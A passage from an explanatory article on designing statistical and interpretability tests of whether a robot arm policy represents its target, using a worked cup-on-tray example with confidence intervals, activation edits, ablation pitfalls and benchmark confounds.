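| A stored place for each name | Misses the tray | Misses the tray | Uses the mat | Lifts the cup |
| Whatever stands near that place | Finds the tray | Misses the tray | Uses the mat | Lifts the cup |
| The named object | Finds the tray | Finds the tray | Finds the tray | Lifts the cup |
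| The outcome, a cup on the tray | Finds the tray | Finds the tray | Finds the tray | Leaves the cup alone |

The testers run the last test only if the policy still finds the tray after the swap. They also fix a rule for reading the results. They count the arm as following its target in a layout if the whole confidence interval for its success rate lies above 50 per cent, and as not following it if the whole interval lies below. They count any other result as undecided.

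### How many trials to run

According to *PhAIL* (2026), a benchmark for real robots, studies in the field typically run 10 to 20 trials, which is too few for most purposes. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) gives 95 per cent confidence intervals for the true success rate of 6 to 51 per cent after two successes in ten trials, and 24 to 76 per cent after five. A percentage alone doesn't show how many trials were run, so the testers should report counts. In an example from *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), one policy succeeded in 15 of 18 trials and another in 11 of 17, which left an 11 per cent probability that the second policy was better.

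These intervals are *Wilson intervals*. For *n* trials with a success rate of *p*, the endpoints are

[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for 95 per cent. For 9 successes in 50 trials, this is (0.218 ± 0.113)/1.077, or 10 to 31 per cent. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends this formula or an exact one for rates near 0 or 1, where the simpler textbook formula is unreliable.

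The testers also need to compare conditions. They plan to edit the policy's activations so that it treats the mat as the target, and to compare this with a random edit of the same size. Suppose the random edit sent the cup to the mat in 20 per cent of trials and the real edit did so in 50 per cent. If both edits run from the same starting scenes, the trials form pairs, and *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) gives the number of pairs needed to detect the difference:

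*n* = [1.96√*d* + 0.84√(*d* − δ²)]² / δ².

Here δ is the gap between the rates, 0.3, and *d* is the share of pairs in which exactly one edit succeeds. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real gap of this size. If sharing a starting scene makes no difference, *d* is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5, and

*n* = (1.386 + 0.538)² / 0.09 ≈ 41.1,

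so the testers need 42 pairs. If the shared scene makes the two edits agree more often, so that *d* is 0.4, they need only 33. They settle on 50, which leaves room for spoiled trials. Finer measurements cost far more. Pinning down a single success rate near one half to within 10 percentage points takes 93 trials, and to within 5 points takes 381.

Fifty trials count as 50 separate pieces of evidence only if they are independent. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) calculates its intervals by resampling whole tasks, because episodes of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) averages repeated runs from the same starting scene before it resamples. The cup testers therefore use 50 different starting positions for the cup instead of ten positions five times each. Even so, 50 trials with the tray in one new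 place give little evidence about how the policy would behave with the tray elsewhere.

The cup test also uses precautions from *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), an unusually thorough comparison of robot policies. In that study, evaluators did not know which policy they were watching, ran the policies in random order, and matched each scene to a reference image laid over the live camera view. In the cup test, whoever arranges the table and records where the cup lands doesn't know whether an edit is active.

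### Running the tests

The testers first check that the policy has the necessary skill. It already carries cups to 20 cm and 80 cm, which covers the swapped layout. For the new place at 50 cm, they steer the arm and the cup to a point just above the tray and let the policy finish. It succeeds in 18 of 20 trials with the two-jaw gripper (70 to 97 per cent) and 17 of 20 with suction (64 to 95 per cent). They also run a scripted program to confirm that the arm can carry the cup to 50 cm from every starting position.

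They then run the behavioural trials in four layouts with both grippers. For the decoder, they use all eight combinations of the named object, its place and the gripper. They record the activations that the action expert reads at the policy's first prediction, before the arm has moved. They fit a linear decoder for the named object on one gripper in the usual layout, then test it on the other gripper in the swapped layout. They also replace "the tray" and "the mat" with "the metal one" and "the cloth one", so the decoder can't rely on familiar words. The arm has to fetch the cup first whichever object the instruction names, so the decoder can't succeed by decoding the next movement.

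The edit changes the activations *h* only along the decoder's own direction *w*, which points from "tray" to "mat":

*h*′ = *h* + (*m* − *w*·*h*)*w*/‖*w*‖².

Here *m* is the average of *w*·*h* in ordinary runs that name the mat. If *w*·*h* is −2, *m* is 3 and *w* has length 1, the edit adds 5 units along *w*. The decoder now outputs "mat", although the instruction still names the tray. New camera images can still guide the arm, which they can't do when whole layers are transplanted.

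The table gives the number of successes out of 50, with 95 per cent intervals. In the first two edit layouts, the tray stays in its usual place. In the last edit layout, the tray is at 70 cm, near the mat's usual place, and the mat is at 20 cm.

| Test | What counts as success | Two-jaw | Suction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual layout | Cup on tray | 47 (84–98%) | 46 (81–97%) |
| Tray moved 10 cm | Cup on tray | 41 (69–90%) | 38 (63–86%) |
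| Tray moved 30 cm | Cup on tray | 9 (10–31%) | 7 (7–26%) |
| Tray and mat swapped | Cup on tray | 4 (3–19%) | 3 (2–16%) |
| Decoder fitted on the other gripper | Names the right object | 46 (81–97%) | 45 (79–96%) |
| Edit to "mat", mat moved 10 cm | Cup on mat | 36 (58–83%) | 34 (54–79%) |
| Edit to "mat", mat moved 30 cm | Cup on mat | 8 (8–29%) | 6 (6–24%) |
| Edit to "mat", tray near the mat's usual place | Cup on mat | 5 (4–21%) | 4 (3–19%) |

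With sixteen 95 per cent intervals, about one will probably miss the true rate by chance, so agreement between the grippers matters more than any single row.

### Reaching a verdict

The decoder transfers between grippers, so the policy has a code for the destination that does not depend on how the arm holds the cup. The code also differs between tray and mat when the arm is about to make the same movement, so it meets the first two conditions for a goal representation. But the code for "tray" could represent either the tray or just the place at 20 cm, because the arm usually goes to 20 cm when asked for the tray, even after a swap.

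The behavioural trials show which of these usually controls the arm. In the swapped layout, the two-jaw gripper put the cup on the mat in 43 of its 46 failures. When the tray was moved 30 cm, it put the cup on the bare table at the old place in 36 of 41 failures. The skill check makes clumsiness an unlikely explanation. But the arm still usually reached the tray when it was moved 10 cm, where a cup released at the old place would have missed, so the policy is not aiming for a fixed release point either.

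The last layout shows that the code stands for a place rather than for the mat, although the short-range edit alone seems to show that it stands for the mat. In the last layout, the mat was in the tray's old place, so a random edit left the cup on the mat in 42 of 50 trials with the two-jaw gripper. The edit to "mat" sent the cup away from the mat and onto the tray in 39 trials. Changing the code had changed where the arm went, and the arm put the cup on whatever was there.

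At 30 cm, the testers compare the real and random edits pair by pair. With the two-jaw gripper, only the real edit put the cup on the mat in seven pairs, and only the random edit did in two. If the edits were equally effective, each of these nine pairs would be a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would occur with probability

2 × (1 + 9 + 36)/2⁹ ≈ 0.18.

This is weak evidence of any effect. But at 10 cm the split was 34 to 1, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about twice in a billion experiments. The calculation is an exact version of *McNemar's test*, which can fail to reach significance even when improvements clearly outnumber regressions. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, 19 improvements against 8 regressions gave a p-value of 0.052, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

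The name selects a stored place, whichever gripper the robot has, and vision then guides the arm to whatever is within about 10 cm of that place. This is not a goal representation, because the redirection fails when the target is farther away or something else has taken its place. The limit is between 10 and 30 cm, and trials at 20 cm would narrow it down.

The nine successes with the tray 30 cm away don't fit this account, since a policy that only moved to a stored place would miss a tray that far off. The policy may also have some information about where the tray is, which the stored place usually overrides, as in π0.5. Blocking the direct route from the instruction to the action expert would test this.

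### Other patterns of results

The table shows the verdicts that other results would have led to. It applies only if the policy passed the skill check, because otherwise its failures have no clear meaning.

| Decoder transfers | Arm follows a moved target | Edit redirects the arm to the new target | Most likely explanation | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The code stands for the named object, or for the outcome, and controls the arm | Start with the cup already on the tray |
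| Yes | Only nearby | Only nearby | The code selects a place, and sight corrects the last part | Put another object near that place |
| Yes | No | Yes | The code can control the arm, but a shortcut usually overrides it | Block the shortcut's route |
| Yes | Yes | No | The arm relies on another code, or a backup hides the effect | Edit other layers and freeze possible backups |
| Yes | No | No | The information is present, but nothing shows that the policy uses it | Try other layers before concluding that it doesn't |
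| No | Yes | Not possible with this decoder | Each gripper has its own code, or the decoder is too simple | Fit a decoder for each gripper and compare them |
| No | No | Not possible with this decoder | Probably a motor pattern | Change the arm's starting posture to find out which kind |

### Errors that mislead

| Error | Sign |
|---|---|
| The decoder reads the scene | It is just as accurate on arbitrary labels for the scenes, or when the instruction is blank |
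| The edit pushes activations outside their normal range | The effect disappears when later units are held within their normal ranges |
| A backup circuit hides an effect | Other components become more active after the removal, and behaviour fails once they are frozen |
| The test layout matches another training task | Successes cluster where the target stands at another task's training location |
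| The testers chose a threshold after seeing the data | No dated record of it exists, and a small change to it reverses the verdict |

An edit that pushes activations outside their normal range can produce the expected behaviour for the wrong reason. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. A network sorts inputs into classes A and B using four activations, and one of its later units computes max(0, *h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃ − *h*₄), which is zero in every normal run. To turn a B into an A, the researchers add the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to a run with activations (0, 0, 1, 0). The unit now outputs 0.5, and the network answers A only because of this unit, which plays no part in its normal answers.

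Checking how unusual the edited activations are can mislead, as Liu and Chen (2026) found in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*. They planted hidden pathways in four language models, so they knew which edits worked through them. The pathways were inactive on all the ordinary test inputs. In one of their two tasks, edits that succeeded through a hidden pathway tended to be closer to normal activations than genuine successes were, by two common measures. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) flags activations more than two standard deviations from normal, but the measure it uses gave inconsistent results in their study.

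Liu and Chen's check holds later units within the ranges seen in normal runs with the same output and measures how much of the edit's effect disappears. They scored the check by how often it ranked a wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a genuine one, where guessing would score 0.5. It scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden pathway drove individual units out of range. When every unit stayed in range and only the combination was abnormal, it scored 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models, so an edit can pass this check and still work through the wrong mechanism. In the cup test, the edit to "mat" at 10 cm works in 36 of 50 trials without the check's restriction and in 33 of 50 with later units held in range, so out-of-range units explain little of the edit's success.

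Edits need the most caution when an optimiser has tuned them to produce a behaviour. In the same task, one such method worked mainly through the planted pathways in 81 to 100 per cent of its successes when those pathways drove individual units out of range. The cup testers avoided this by using a direction from the decoder, which they had not fitted to the arm's behaviour.

Removing activity can mislead in the opposite way, by appearing to have little effect. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that after researchers knocked out one attention layer in a language model, another layer compensated. Suppose one component of the cup policy pushes the arm towards the tray with a strength of 3. A backup contributes nothing while that component works, but 2.5 when it is missing. Removing the component lowers the total only from 3 to 2.5, so the component looks unimportant. If the testers also freeze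 the backup at its original value of 0, the total falls to 0.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) applied this kind of freezing to the small language model GPT-2, and the model's margin in favour of the right answer shrank. The backups had also responded more strongly as the researchers removed more of the main circuit. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) points out that setting a component to zero changes it by a different amount than setting it to its average, and that these edits sometimes push it outside its normal range. Some apparent compensation may therefore come from the edit itself, so testers should try several sizes of change.

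In the swapped layout, the tray stands at the mat's training location, so successes there need the same caution as those after swaps in LIBERO-Object. Scores in the usual layout are even weaker evidence. For *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (2026), Jiang, Tan and colleagues built a small policy that could not read and received only a code number for each task. It still scored between 98.8 and 100 per cent on three of LIBERO's four groups of tasks. CALVIN, another benchmark, always puts the blocks in the same positions in its official test. When the team drew new positions from the range used in training, one policy's average fell from 4.17 completed tasks out of five to 3.14.

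The cup testers fixed their threshold of 50 per cent in advance, but any threshold from 31 to 54 per cent would have led to the same conclusion. The number of trials also needs to be fixed in advance. If a team tests for a difference after 50 trials, finds none, then adds 50 more and tests again, its risk of a false alarm rises from 5 to about 8 per cent.

*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) offers a *sequential test* that avoids this problem. Evaluators set the maximum number of trials and the acceptable risk beforehand, and can then check the results after every trial and stop early. One robot policy for cleaning up a spill succeeded in 80 per cent of familiar scenes and 28 per cent of altered ones, and sequential tests detected the difference after 7 to 14 trials in each condition. For success rates of 59 and 68 per cent, the tests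 had not reached a decision after 100. Evaluators who stop early also need a confidence interval designed for early stopping, because a Wilson interval assumes the number of trials was fixed from the start.
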